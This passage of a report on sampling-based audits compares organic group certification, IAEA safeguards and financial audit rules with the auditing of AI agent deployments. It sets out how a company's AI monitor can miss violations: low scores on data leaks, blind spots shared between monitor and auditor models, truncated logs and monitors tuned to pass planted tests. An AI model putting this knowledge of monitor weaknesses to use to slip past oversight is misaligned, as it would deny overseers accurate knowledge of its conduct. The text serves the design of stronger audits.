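| IAF surveillance audit (0.6 × √N) | 6 | 27 | 135 |
| RSPO, before any risk multiplier (0.8 × √N) | 8 | 36 | 179 |
| IAF first audit (√N) | 10 | 45 | 224 |
| US organic rule | 14 | 63 | 1,000 |
| EU organic rule | 10 | 100 | 2,500, across 25 groups |

Under a square-root rule, the number of visits also depends on how the organisation divides its members into groups. One group of 50,000 farmers needs 224 visits, but the same farmers split into 25 groups of 2,000 need 45 visits per group, or 1,125 in total. An AI company under this rule would need far fewer audits if it registered all its deployments as one group.

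IAF limits the reduction in visits for companies with several layers of offices by applying the square root to each layer separately. In its example, a company has 4 national offices, 27 regional offices and 1,700 local branches. Auditors visit 2, 6 and 42 of these respectively, and the 42 should include a branch under every regional office. The American requirement to visit each production unit works in a similar way. Under a fixed percentage such as the EU's, splitting a large group barely changes the total sample size.

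### What these samples would find

The next table gives each rule's detection probability under two assumptions. In the middle columns, 3 per cent of members break the rules. In the last two, three members do, whatever the size of the group. The two assumptions are the same for a group of 100. The figures apply if certifiers choose every farm at random and never miss a violation on a farm they inspect, so real audits of the same size could do worse.

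| Rule | 100 members, 3 violators | 2,000 members, 60 violators | 50,000 members, 1,500 violators | 2,000 members, 3 violators | 50,000 members, 3 violators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAF surveillance audit | 17% | 56% | 98% | 4% | 0.8% |
| RSPO, before any risk multiplier | 22% | 67% | 99.6% | 5% | 1.1% |
| IAF first audit | 27% | 75% | 99.9% | 7% | 1.3% |
| US organic rule | 37% | 86% | over 99.9% | 9% | 6% |
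| EU organic rule | 27% | 96% | over 99.9% | 14% | 14% |

If violators make up a constant share of the group, detection becomes more likely as the group grows under every rule, because the number of visits rises. If the number of violators is constant, detection under the square-root rule becomes less likely as the group grows. The chance of visiting one particular farm is √N divided by N, or 1/√N, which is 10 per cent in a group of 100, 2.2 per cent in a group of 2,000 and less than half a per cent in a group of 50,000.

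With a fixed percentage, the chance of visiting any particular farm does not fall as the group grows. The EU's 5 per cent rule gives a 14 per cent chance of catching at least one of three violators, whether they are in a group of 2,000 members or in 25 such groups combined. Under the American rule, the sample grows with the square root of group size up to 4,900 members and is a fixed percentage above that, so the chance of visiting any particular farm never drops below 2 per cent.

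None of the rules works well for small groups. A certifier who wanted a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of three violators among 100 farmers would have to visit 63 of them, but the American rule, the strictest at that size, requires only 14 visits. For an AI company with a hundred deployments, inspecting all of them might be affordable and more informative than inspecting a sample sized by any of these rules.

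IAF's sample is also weaker evidence about a whole company than the table suggests, because only a quarter of it has to be random. Certifiers choose the rest for variety, taking account of complaints, earlier findings, size and recent changes. For a company with 2,000 sites, 12 of the 45 sites visited have to be random. If 3 per cent of all sites break the rules, 12 random visits have a 31 per cent chance of finding a violator. If all 12 sites are clean, the violation rate could still be as high as 22 per cent. The other 33 visits cannot narrow that estimate, because the certifier did not choose those sites at random.

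Certifiers do not always reach even the minimum. One in Togo capped its sample regardless of group size.

IAF partly makes up for its small samples with rules on what happens after a certifier finds a fault at one site. The company must investigate whether other sites have the same fault, and the certifier must enlarge the sample or visit more often until it is satisfied that control has been restored. A major fault at any site blocks the certificate for all of them until the company corrects it, and the company may not avoid this by dropping the site from its application. A similar rule for AI would stop a company from deleting a faulty deployment just before certification and presenting the rest as clean.

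### Whether sampling is lawful at all

The American dispute over group certification continued after the 2023 rule. Pratum Farm, a hazelnut grower in Oregon, sued the Department of Agriculture, arguing that the Organic Foods Production Act of 1990 requires a certifier to inspect every farm every year. The Act calls for annual on-site inspection of each certified farm and handling operation. If each member's land is a certified farm, a certifier who visits 2 per cent of the members breaks the law. The department's rule instead treats the whole group as one certified operation, which the certifier inspects every year.

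A federal court dismissed the case in 2024 because Pratum Farm had not shown the kind of injury that would give it standing to sue over the rule. An appeals court affirmed the dismissal in July 2025. Neither ruling decided what counts as a certified farm under the Act, so a plaintiff who could show such an injury might raise the question again.

The complaint is easy to understand from the position of a farmer with an individual certificate, who pays for an outside inspection every year. Under the American formula, a grower in a group of 2,000 could expect an inspection about every 32 years if the certifier chose at random, and a grower in a group of 50,000 about every 50 years. All three may sell under the same label.

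IFOAM and the Organic Trade Association, which represents organic businesses in North America, defended group certification. They argued that the internal control system already inspects every farm each year, and that also requiring an outside inspection would shut many smallholders out of the organic market.

The dispute therefore depends on how reliable internal inspections are. If internal inspectors are competent and honest, each farm in a group gets about as much scrutiny as an individually certified one, plus some outside checks. But if they approve whatever they see, the only real inspection is the certifier's small sample, which can find little, as the table above shows.

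Outside inspection of every farm has a mixed record too. USDA supported its 2023 rule partly with the case of a Minnesota farmer indicted in 2022 over more than $46 million of grain. He held his own organic certificate, but used synthetic fertilisers and pesticides and bought conventional grain to sell as organic. The department had more success around the Black Sea, where it compared expected with actual yields, traced supply chains and identified suspicious shipments. At least 180 operations there, 60 per cent of the total, lost their certification. Neither example involved a sampled group, and losing a certificate does not prove fraud, but they suggest that the kind of check matters at least as much as the number of farms visited. For AI, comparing a company's records of what its agents did with a bank's or customer's own records might reveal more than reading additional sessions.

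### What larger samples cost

For 50,000 farmers, the EU rule requires 2,500 outside visits a year, compared with 1,000 under the American rule and 224 at a first audit under the IAF rule. The EU rule also requires the farmers to form at least 25 groups, each with its own certificate, inspectors and manager, so the visits are only part of the added cost. Producers have complained at least as much about the conditions for forming a group as about the visits.

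The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) accepted much of that complaint. It acknowledged that farmers had faced administrative costs and had to reorganise existing cooperatives and associations to comply, and that these difficulties kept small producers out of groups. It also warned that reorganisation outside the EU could interrupt supplies. The original law, *Regulation (EU) 2018/848*, had made some farmers' eligibility depend on whether an individual certificate would cost them more than 2 per cent of their organic turnover.

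Cost figures specific to groups are hard to find. *The cost of being organic* (Garrone, 2026) reports that organic producers spend between 5 and 20 per cent of annual turnover on complying with regulation. That range covers all compliance costs for organic producers in general, so it does not show how much the 5 per cent sample adds. USDA estimated that its entire 2023 rule would cost about $19 million a year and bring benefits of about $33 million, but most of the rule concerns imports, traders and record-keeping.

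The Commission proposed to abolish the turnover test and to admit farms of up to 10 hectares, twice the existing limit. The proposal would also let a group belong to a cooperative or association that already has legal personality, so many groups would not have to found a new body. In May, the Council of the EU (2026) proposed keeping financial criteria as an alternative to the 10-hectare limit, so that farmers could also qualify with an organic turnover of up to €50,000 or a standard output of up to €30,000.

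Neither proposal changed the 5 per cent sample or the cap of 2,000 members. After the October deal on the revision, the Fair Trade Advocacy Office was still waiting for the final wording on groups, and it asked the Commission to keep certification "accessible and proportionate" in the detailed rules. The Council had not yet endorsed the revision in late November, and EUbusiness' *EU Council and Parliament strike deal to update rules on organic farming* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the target for adoption.

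If larger farms join while the sample stays at one member in twenty, each farm the certifier leaves out will represent more produce. A sample size based only on the number of members doesn't reflect how much each one could do wrong. An AI audit would have the same weakness if it weighted a deployment that drafts birthday messages and one that approves loans equally.

### Starting from the harm: nuclear safeguards

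The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons. Its inspectors often face a store with hundreds of sealed containers and too little time to measure them all. They begin with what the agency calls a significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of material from which somebody might be able to make a nuclear explosive. For most plutonium, it is 8 kilograms.

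Suppose a store holds 500 containers with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each. Anyone who wanted 8 kilograms would have to empty four of them. The inspectors therefore need a sample large enough to include at least one of four falsified containers with the required probability. The usual approximation is:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/k))

N is the number of containers, k is the number that a diverter would have to falsify, and β is the chance the agency will accept of missing all the falsified ones. For a 90 per cent detection probability, β is 0.1 and the formula gives a sample of 219 containers. For 50 per cent, it gives 80. The square-root rule would give 23, with a 17 per cent chance of including at least one of the four falsified containers.

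The share of containers that inspectors must measure does not fall as the store grows, because the material missing from four empty containers is still enough for a weapon. With 5,000 containers, they would have to measure about 2,190. Nuclear inspectors thus plan for a fixed number of violations, the case in which the square-root rule performs worst.

A diverter might instead take half a kilogram from each of sixteen containers. The formula then requires inspectors to check only 68 containers, but they must measure each one precisely enough to notice that a quarter of its contents is missing. The IAEA therefore combines quick measurements of many items, to find empty or fake ones, with slower, more exact measurements of fewer items, to find small losses. An AI auditor could similarly run an automated search for gross violations over many sessions and have experts study a smaller number for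 subtle ones.

To plan an AI audit this way, someone must first decide how many violating deployments would be intolerable. If a regulator set that number at 20 out of 2,000 customer-service deployments and wanted a 90 per cent chance of catching at least one, the auditor would have to inspect 218. Inspecting only the square root of 2,000, about 45, would give a 37 per cent chance. If a single faulty deployment could do intolerable damage, k is 1 and the auditor must inspect 90 per cent of the deployments capable of such damage. In practice, that means inspecting every deployment that could do such damage and sampling only the others.

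The IAEA's 8-kilogram figure has a reasonable basis in physics. No comparable figure exists for AI, and companies and regulators would probably disagree about how many leaks or unauthorised payments count as serious. A regulator that adopted the square-root rule would still be accepting some number of undetected violations, but would never have to state that number.

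## Using an external sample to test the internal monitor

A certifier that visits 45 of 2,000 farms does so mainly to test the internal inspectors, according to the inspection rules of Kiwa BCS, one such certifier. It is unlikely to find three violators from so few visits. An external auditor could likewise use a sample of sessions to test a company's monitor.

### Comparing two verdicts on the same farm

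Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/771* (2021), the certifier decides whether an internal control system has failed by counting the breaches that the system's own inspectors missed and investigating their cause and nature. For example, an inspector who overlooks one bottle of pesticide is a smaller problem than one who fills in reports without visiting. The regulation does not set a number of missed breaches at which the system fails.

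The agreement rate between the internal inspector and the certifier is a poor measure of the system. If 3 per cent of farms break the rules, an internal inspector who approved every farm without visiting any would still agree with an accurate certifier 97 per cent of the time. The miss rate, the share of violators the internal inspector fails to catch, is more useful but harder to estimate, because a random sample of 100 farms contains only about three violators. If the internal inspector caught two of the three, the estimated miss rate would be one third, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 91 per cent.

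Benzing and Piepho (2021), in *A Proposal for Improving Organic Group Certification*, propose putting a number on an internal control system's performance and choosing the sample size by ordinary survey sampling instead of the square root. In survey sampling, the certifier first decides how precise the answer has to be. To estimate a share q to within a margin e, with 95 per cent confidence, the sample needed from a large group is:

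n = 1.96² × q × (1 − q) / e²

Suppose the certifier expects that internal inspectors have wrongly passed about 5 per cent of farms, and wants to know the true figure to within 3 percentage points. The formula gives a sample of 203 farms. With the standard correction for smaller populations, the certifier needs 202 farms from a group of 50,000, 185 from 2,000 and 68 from 100. Sampling the square root of the group's size would give 224, 45 and 10 farms, which is about right for the largest group and much too small for the others.

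Measuring the miss rate to within 10 percentage points could take about 96 violators. If 3 per cent of farmers break the rules, the certifier would have to visit about 3,200 farms to find that many, which is more than an EU group is allowed to have. When violations are rare, an auditor must either set an upper limit on the number missed or find another source of violations to test the system.

Kiwa BCS also varies its minimum sample with the quality of the internal control system. This is sensible for a group with an audit history, but in the first year the certifier learns that quality from the sample itself. A cautious certifier could start by assuming the system is weak and reduce the sample after good results.

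The EU regulation requires certifiers to choose farms for re-inspection by risk, taking account of the volume and value of production and the likelihood of a breach. Internal inspectors may well be more careful on those farms, or face harder cases there, so their miss rate there may differ from their rate across the whole group.

Seeing the internal verdict first can also sway the auditor. A farm certifier, for example, arrives with the internal report in hand, which makes agreeing with it easy. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a proposal for auditing doctors and AI models that diagnose the same patients, requires doctors to record their diagnosis before they see the model's. The audit then scores both against a reference standard fixed in advance. An AI auditor could likewise judge each session before seeing the monitor's verdict. The auditor would also need written rules on what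 counts as a violation, because when the two disagree, the monitor may be right.

### How financial auditors rely on a client's controls

Financial auditors cannot examine every transaction either, and they have a formula for trading a client's checks against their own. The audit risk model gives the chance of approving accounts that contain a serious error:

Audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

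Inherent risk is the chance that a serious error arises. Control risk is the chance that the client's own controls fail to prevent or correct it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests then miss it. In an AI audit, control risk corresponds to the monitor's miss rate, and detection risk is one minus the auditor's detection probability.

An auditor can fix an acceptable audit risk and calculate the highest detection risk it allows. Suppose the auditor accepts an audit risk of 5 per cent and puts inherent risk at 80 per cent. If the controls miss a quarter of errors, detection risk can be as high as 25 per cent, because 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.25 is 0.05. If the controls catch no errors, control risk is 100 per cent and detection risk can be at most 6.25 per cent. To detect a fault present in 1 per cent of a large population, the auditor would need to inspect 138 items in the first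 case and 276 in the second.

Auditors must test controls before relying on them. Such tests can spare them direct testing of the accounts, according to Wolters Kluwer (2021), which sells audit software. The more an auditor relies on a control, the larger the sample needed to test it, according to *Tests of Controls*, Varsity Tutors' study guide for accounting exams. Even one failure can matter if it points to a systematic fault. An auditor who tests a control partway through the year must also find out what changed afterwards. For an AI monitor, that would include changes to its underlying model, its instructions or its threshold for raising a flag.

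Under ISA 610, the international standard on using internal auditors' work, an external auditor may use that work only after judging that the internal auditors' position in the organisation protects their objectivity, that they are competent, and that they work systematically, with quality control of their own. Even then, the external auditor repeats some of the work, relies on it less where it involves more judgement or greater risk, and remains solely responsible for the audit opinion.

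Organic certifiers apply similar tests when they check internal inspectors' competence and conflicts of interest. At an AI company, a monitoring team would do worse on the objectivity condition if it reported to the manager whose product it monitors. To check competence, the auditor could confirm that the monitor is the version the company uses, then run it on sessions the auditor chooses.

### Sessions the monitor did not flag

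Suppose a company's agents complete one million sessions in a month. The monitor flags 2,000 of them, and human reviewers conclude that 500 broke the rules. An auditor who re-examines the flagged sessions can confirm that the other 1,500, or three-quarters, were false alarms. But the auditor cannot tell from the flagged sessions whether the company had 510 violations that month or 5,000, because any violations the monitor missed are among the 998,000 sessions it did not flag.

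The auditor therefore draws 3,000 of the unflagged sessions at random, reads them and finds no violations. By the rule of three, up to 0.1 per cent of all unflagged sessions, or about 1,000, could still be violations. The monitor may have caught every violation, or it may have caught only a third of 1,500. The table shows how many clean sessions the auditor would need to read to rule out poor performance.

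| Unflagged sessions read, all clean | Violations the monitor may have missed | Lowest plausible share caught |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | about 1,000 | 33% |
| 6,000 | about 500 | 50% |
| 30,000 | about 100 | 83% |
| 54,000 | about 55 | 90% |

If the auditor had found two violations in the 3,000 sessions, the best estimate would be about 665 missed violations and a catch rate of 43 per cent. The number missed could still plausibly range from about 80 to 2,400, and the monitor's catch rate from 86 down to 17 per cent. The auditor would at least know that the monitor misses some violations, and could study the two cases to find out why.

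If the auditor recognises only half of the violations, the monitor could have missed up to about 2,000 violations and caught only a fifth of the total, even though the auditor found none in 3,000 sessions.

### Sampling by the monitor's score

If a monitor gives each session a suspicion score and flags those above a threshold, the auditor can concentrate on sessions that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 10,000 unflagged sessions fall in that band and another 988,000 scored lower. The monitor has missed 400 violations, 360 of them in the band and 40 among the lower-scoring sessions. A simple random sample of 3,000 unflagged sessions would include only about one violation on average and would have a 30 per cent chance of including none.

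If the auditor instead reads 1,000 sessions from the band and 2,000 from the rest, the 1,000 should contain about 36 violations. That would suggest about 360 in the whole band, with a plausible range of 250 to 470. The monitor must then have missed at least 250 or so, so it caught no more than two thirds of all violations. The company could respond by lowering the threshold, which would give its reviewers 10,000 more sessions to read and let them catch about 360 more violations.

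The low-scoring sessions are harder to clear. If all 2,000 sessions sampled from that group are clean, nearly 1,500 violations could still remain there, more than the upper limit from a clean simple random sample of 3,000. The auditor can justify a smaller figure only by assuming that a low score is good evidence that a session is clean. This assumption fails for the kinds of violation the monitor misses. For example, a monitor that doesn't recognise data leaks will give them low scores. The auditor should therefore keep reading a good number of low-scoring sessions and look for separate evidence of how the monitor scores real violations.

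### Planting known violations

The auditor can get that evidence by planting sessions it knows to be violations. Suppose it mixes 300 of them, unlabelled, into the ordinary stream, and the monitor flags 240. The monitor's catch rate on planted cases is 80 per cent, with a plausible range of 75 to 84. If real violations are as easy to catch as planted ones, the 500 the monitor caught imply a total of about 625. The monitor would then have missed about 125, probably between 95 and 165, far fewer than the 1,000 that the clean sample could not rule out.

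Planted cases can also test the auditor. An audit team member who isn't one of the readers can add a few to the 3,000 sessions and count how many the readers notice. Without this check, an auditor might treat a clean sample as evidence about the monitor when the readers had missed the violations.

The auditor should plant harmless sessions too, because a monitor could catch every violation by flagging everything. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) ask that reports give an auditor's detection and false-flag rates together wherever they have been measured. They describe a company that tested its own tool for verifying digital records and found no false flags on 60 clean controls. By the rule of three, the tool's false-flag rate could still be as high as 5 per cent. At that rate, a monitor reading a million sessions would raise 50,000 false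 alarms.

The catch rate on planted cases depends on what the auditor plants. Suppose half of the 300 are unauthorised deletions, of which the monitor catches 95 per cent, and half are data leaks, of which it catches 65 per cent. It catches 80 per cent of the planted cases, but if nine in ten real violations are leaks, it catches only 68 per cent of real violations. The auditor cannot learn the real mix from this test. Planted cases may also be too obvious, and a company that has seen them can tune its monitor to pass. The auditor would reduce both problems by adapting real violations from other companies and using new cases for each audit.

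Planted cases can test the monitor only on kinds of violation that someone has thought of. If the monitor misses every violation of some unfamiliar kind, its score on planted cases stays at 80 per cent however many of those violations occur. The random sample still helps, because its limit of about 1,000 covers missed violations of every kind, but only if the auditor would recognise an unfamiliar violation on reading it.

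### Blind spots that the auditor shares

An auditor who has to read 54,000 sessions will probably use an AI model for much of the work. If that model belongs to the same family as the monitor, the two may miss the same violations. The auditor can then catch most violations in general but few of those the monitor missed, which are the only violations in a sample of unflagged sessions.

Ghanem and Al-Bander express this with a standard formula for two reviewers whose errors are correlated. If the monitor misses a violation with probability a, the auditor misses it with probability b, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then:

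Chance that both miss = a × b + ρ × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

If the miss rates a and b are both 10 per cent and the misses are uncorrelated, 1 per cent of violations get past both reviewers, and the auditor catches 90 per cent of what the monitor missed. If the misses are perfectly correlated, both reviewers miss the same 10 per cent, and the auditor catches none of what the monitor missed.

Measured correlations for AI models fall in between. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compared the errors of nine AI judges on 1,000 items and found an average correlation of 0.39 between pairs. Together, the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. About half of the wrong labels on those items came from one shared tendency to see contradictions too readily.

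If the errors of a monitor and an auditor had that correlation and each missed 10 per cent of violations, the auditor would catch about 55 per cent of the monitor's misses. The 3,000 clean sessions would then be consistent with up to about 1,800 missed violations. However, these judges were labelling items, and nobody has shown that the errors of models auditing agents are as strongly correlated.

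Choosing another vendor's model helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, all now superseded. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another set the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Sharing a developer added only about two percentage points to this agreement on the first set and seven on the second, so most of it was also present between models from different companies. More accurate models had more similar errors, which suggests that better models alone will not solve the problem.

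Kim and colleagues also tested what happens when one model grades another. Judges accepted wrong answers that matched their own, so they overrated models less accurate than themselves, and some markedly overrated models from their own developer. A related model reviewing a monitor could overrate it in the same way.

Combining models from different vendors can still be useful. In *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), models from the Claude family both wrote and audited the instructions for a system of agents. Models from OpenAI, Google and xAI then searched a public test version with planted defects. Each vendor's model missed different defects, but together the three found them all. The set of planted defects was small, and the other vendors' models did not audit the real instructions, so the fact that the Claude models found no remaining defects in those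 is still weak evidence.

Some violations escape any reviewer who reads one session at a time. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) gives the example of a rule that one customer's data must not influence what an agent tells another. An answer that breaks this rule can look harmless on its own, and the leak appears only when someone changes the first customer's data and compares the agent's new answer with the old one. AI monitors that only imagined the second run scored 50.4 per cent, about the same as guessing. When they had the result of a real second run and a rule for comparing the two, they scored 90 per cent. An auditor who re-runs some sessions with altered data could therefore find leaks that neither the monitor nor a second reader of the same log would notice.

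Xu also tested nine AI monitors on leaks that were fully visible in a single record. A 20-line program caught all of them without error, while the monitors averaged 60.9 per cent on a test where guessing would score 50 per cent. The same study shows the danger of relying on agreement. Two leading AI models judged an early version of Xu's test sound, but a simple statistical check then revealed a bias that invalidated three findings.

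Human auditors share no software with the monitor, but they may struggle with the same hard cases. In a 1986 experiment cited by Ghanem and Al-Bander, Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written independently to one specification. The versions failed together far more often than independent errors would explain. In the worked example in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, doctors and an AI model also make errors on the same patients more often than they would by chance.

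It is hard to show that two reviewers are independent. In that example the doctors are wrong in 9.5 per cent of cases and the model in 7.5 per cent, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong in only 0.71 per cent, or about seven cases in a thousand. A pair with independent errors would pass the proposed test in just 3 per cent of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60 per cent of audits with 20,000. An AI auditor could rarely prove independence from the results of one audit, and would have to argue for it partly from how the two reviewers work and what they have in common.

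### Grading an auditor's independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading that independence from 0 to 3 in three respects: who controls the auditor, which technical components the auditor shares with the system under audit, and who could have altered the evidence.

| Grade | Control of the auditor | Shared components | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | Same model family and version, tools, safeguards and hosting | The agent's own account |
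| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | A different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs under the provider's control |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the auditee pays | A different model family, vendor and tools, with at most a shared cloud | Signed logs with an outside witness, which expose later changes |
| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared learned component, and disclosed origins | Records from protected hardware, which prevents the provider from inventing them |

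The overall grade is the lowest of the three. A regulator's own auditor has the strongest mandate, but would still get 0 if they used the auditee's model to review the agent's account of itself. Professional rules mostly cover the first column. ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, covers impartiality but not shared models or the integrity of logs.

Ghanem and Al-Bander built a mathematical model to compare audit arrangements by the chance that an audit would find and report a fault the agent had missed. Of the faults they consider hardest to catch, an outside firm that used the auditee's model family and tamper-evident logs would report 8.9 per cent, while an internal team with an unrelated model and the strongest evidence would report 51.6 per cent. On these numbers, a company would gain more from changing the auditor's model than from hiring an outsider.

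That comparison depends on values the authors chose. They assume that 90 per cent of a same-family auditor's misses share a cause with the agent's, and that an internal team reports only 60 per cent of the faults it finds. They warn against quoting the results as detection rates for real systems. Still, the 90 per cent figure implies that an auditor who misses one violation in ten overall would catch only about 10 per cent of those the first reviewer missed. If this held between a monitor and its auditor, the 3,000 clean sessions would be compatible with some 10,000 missed violations, and the monitor might have caught fewer than one violation in twenty.

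Adding more auditors of the same family may not help. In the model, any number of them would still miss 9 per cent of faults, because there are some faults that no auditor in the family can catch. Toeda, who replicated the calculations, pointed out that data on pairs of reviewers cannot establish such a floor. For nine reviewers from different vendors, in one model consistent with the pair data all nine miss the same 4.6 per cent of faults, and in another they all miss the same 0.9 per cent. Kohli's 51 items on which every judge failed suggest that whole panels do share some errors, at least in labelling tasks. To find out whether the same is true of audits, researchers would have to plant faults and test panels of three or more.

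The grades also depend on knowing where a model came from. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore allow no more than grade 1 for shared components if either party withholds the origins of its model.

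Even the best-protected log can be incomplete. The company that tested its own verification instrument excluded 82 web addresses from its records because the instrument might have read them only in part. For 74 of them, reading stopped exactly at the instrument's size limit of about 8 megabytes. Each of these records could be authentic and unaltered but still lack the end of the page. If an AI company's logging cut off long sessions in the same way, the monitor and the auditor would both read the shortened record and miss any violation after the cut. Ghanem and Al-Bander ask auditors to state, for every record that supports a conclusion, whether it is complete, which population it came from and what the auditor left out.

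## The theory of how detection probability deters cheating

An audit may prevent many violations even if it finds few, as long as the people who could break the rules expect it to catch them. Economists and game theorists have studied how likely detection must be, and how large the penalty must be, to deter cheating.

### When a violation pays

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumed that people commit an offence if they expect more benefit from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. For somebody who cares only about the average result in money, a violation pays if:

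Gain > detection probability × penalty

If an external auditor inspects 100 of a company's 10,000 deployments and recognises 80 per cent of violations, a single violating deployment has a 0.8 per cent chance of being detected. To deter violations, the penalty must exceed 125 times the gain. If breaking the rule saves €1,000, a fine of €100,000 is too small.

Becker's condition depends on how likely the violator thinks detection is. A penalty of 20 times the gain is enough to deter a manager who thinks the risk is 5 per cent, even if the true risk is 0.8 per cent. Anyone who learns how few deployments the auditor inspects may become harder to deter.

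The condition also assumes that the manager is risk-neutral, so that halving the detection probability and doubling the penalty cancel out. A cautious manager would be deterred by a smaller penalty, while one who enjoys gambling might accept a tiny chance of ruin. Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly believe that changing the probability of conviction affects crime more than changing the punishment. If they are right, a fine of 125 times the gain with a 0.8 per cent chance of detection deters less than a fine of 2.5 times the gain with a 40 per cent chance, although the average loss is the same.

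Finally, the violator must be able to pay the fine. A firm with €10 million in assets cannot lose more than that, however large the fine. At a detection risk of 0.8 per cent, its expected loss is at most €80,000, so no fine will deter a violation from which it gains more.

### Why penalise the whole group

The calculation changes if one organisation decides how much cheating to tolerate. If it allows violations in 1 per cent of its 10,000 members, the same audit has about a 55 per cent chance of finding at least one. A penalty of about 1.8 times the organisation's total gain is then enough to deter it. The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of cheating, assuming that each violation is worth €1,000 to the organisation and that a single finding triggers the group sanction.

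| Violating members | Total gain | Chance of a finding | Penalty needed | Penalty as a multiple of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €1,000 | 0.8% | €125,000 | 125 |
| 10 | €10,000 | 7.7% | €130,000 | 13 |
| 100 | €100,000 | 55% | €181,000 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | €1,000,000 | over 99.9% | €1,000,000 | 1.0 |

The multiple falls quickly, mostly because the total gain rises. The penalty never falls below €125,000. A single farmer could not pay that much, but under a group sanction, 10,000 farmers could pay €181,000 at about €18 each. The sanction must also be large enough for the worst case, because a group deterred from 100 violations by a €181,000 penalty might still gain from committing 1,000.

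A group sanction does little by itself to deter an individual member. Suppose the certificate is worth €5 million a year to the group, or €500 to each member. A farmer who cheats in an otherwise honest group adds 0.8 percentage points to the risk of losing it. That costs the group €40,000 on average, but the cheater's share of the loss is only €4, while the gain from cheating is €1,000.

The group therefore has to deter its members through its own internal control system. If internal inspectors visit every farm and catch 80 per cent of violations, a penalty of more than €1,250 makes a violation worth €1,000 unprofitable. A three-year expulsion would cost the farmer €1,500, which is enough.

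The external auditor inspects too few members to deter them directly, but the group sanction gives the group a financial reason to pay for those inspectors. If 100 members are cheating and the inspectors find and correct 80 of the violations, the group's risk of losing its certificate falls from 55 to 15 per cent. That reduction is worth about €2 million a year, or €200 per member.

Group sanctions punish honest members along with the cheaters. In this example, 9,900 farmers could lose their certified market because of what 100 others did, even if they had no way of knowing about it or preventing it. At an AI company, the sanction would hurt teams whose deployments followed the rules and customers who relied on those deployments. Certifiers are also reluctant to impose such a severe penalty, which weakens its deterrent effect. If they withdraw the certificate in only one of every ten cases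 that call for it, a €5 million sanction deters no more than a €500,000 sanction that is always imposed.

Group sanctions can also encourage concealment. If a manager hides a violation, the external auditor has only a 0.8 per cent chance of finding it. The group would lose a €5 million certificate if the auditor did, so hiding the violation costs the group €40,000 on average. The manager therefore has a financial reason to hide any violation that would cost more than that to report. Almost any manager would be tempted to hide a violation if reporting it could also lead to the group losing its certificate.

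IFOAM's rules reduce this temptation by penalising the group for failing to detect breaches or act on them, rather than for having them. An AI scheme could treat violations that a company reports and corrects leniently, and reserve the group sanction for those it missed or hid. Even then, a company might prefer a weak monitor that leaves it with little to report. The auditor can counter this only by testing the monitor directly, for example with planted violations.

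The case for a group sanction is weaker for AI companies than for farmers, because a company already pays the penalties for all its deployments. A regulator could fine it slightly more than €125,000 for every violation the auditor finds. If the company had 100 violations, the auditor would find 0.8 of them on average, and the expected fine would just exceed the €100,000 gain. That fine would work equally well for 1,000 violations. Withdrawing the certificate would still be useful if regulators could not fine the company, or if customers valued the certificate more than the company feared the fines.

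### When the auditor also has a choice

Becker's condition takes the detection probability as given, but an auditor who is confident that a company complies has little reason to spend money checking. Inspection games model the auditor's and the company's decisions together. Researchers developed them for arms control in the 1960s, and *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later uses in auditing, accounting and environmental surveillance.

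The table shows a small example with invented payoffs. An inspection costs the auditor 1. A violation costs the auditor 10 if nobody inspects. If the auditor inspects and catches it early, it costs 5, plus 1 for the inspection. The company gains 10 from a violation but pays a penalty of 100 if the auditor inspects, for a net loss of 90.

| | Company complies | Company violates |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor inspects | Auditor −1, company 0 | Auditor −6, company −90 |
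| Auditor does not inspect | Auditor 0, company 0 | Auditor −10, company +10 |

No combination of fixed choices is stable. If the auditor always inspects, the company complies and the inspections are wasted. If the auditor stops, the company starts to violate, which gives the auditor a reason to inspect again. The only equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, is a mixed one where both choose at random. The auditor inspects with probability 10 per cent and the company violates with probability 20 per cent. At these rates, the expected payoff is 0 for the company and −2 for the auditor, whichever choice each makes.

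If a regulator doubles the penalty to 200, the auditor needs to inspect only 5 per cent of the time to keep the company indifferent. The company still violates 20 per cent of the time, because its violation rate has to keep the auditor indifferent and the auditor's payoffs do not include the penalty. Tsebelis (1990) concluded from a similar game between criminals and police that, under a wide range of conditions, harsher penalties do not change criminal behaviour at equilibrium.

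In this game, lowering the cost of an inspection from 1 to 0.5 would reduce the violation rate from 20 to 10 per cent. This supports using AI to make audits cheaper, provided that the cheaper inspections catch as many violations. *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices* (Franckx, 2002) shows that penalties become irrelevant if an inspection costs the enforcer more than catching even the worst violator is worth. The enforcer then never inspects, and nobody spends anything on compliance.

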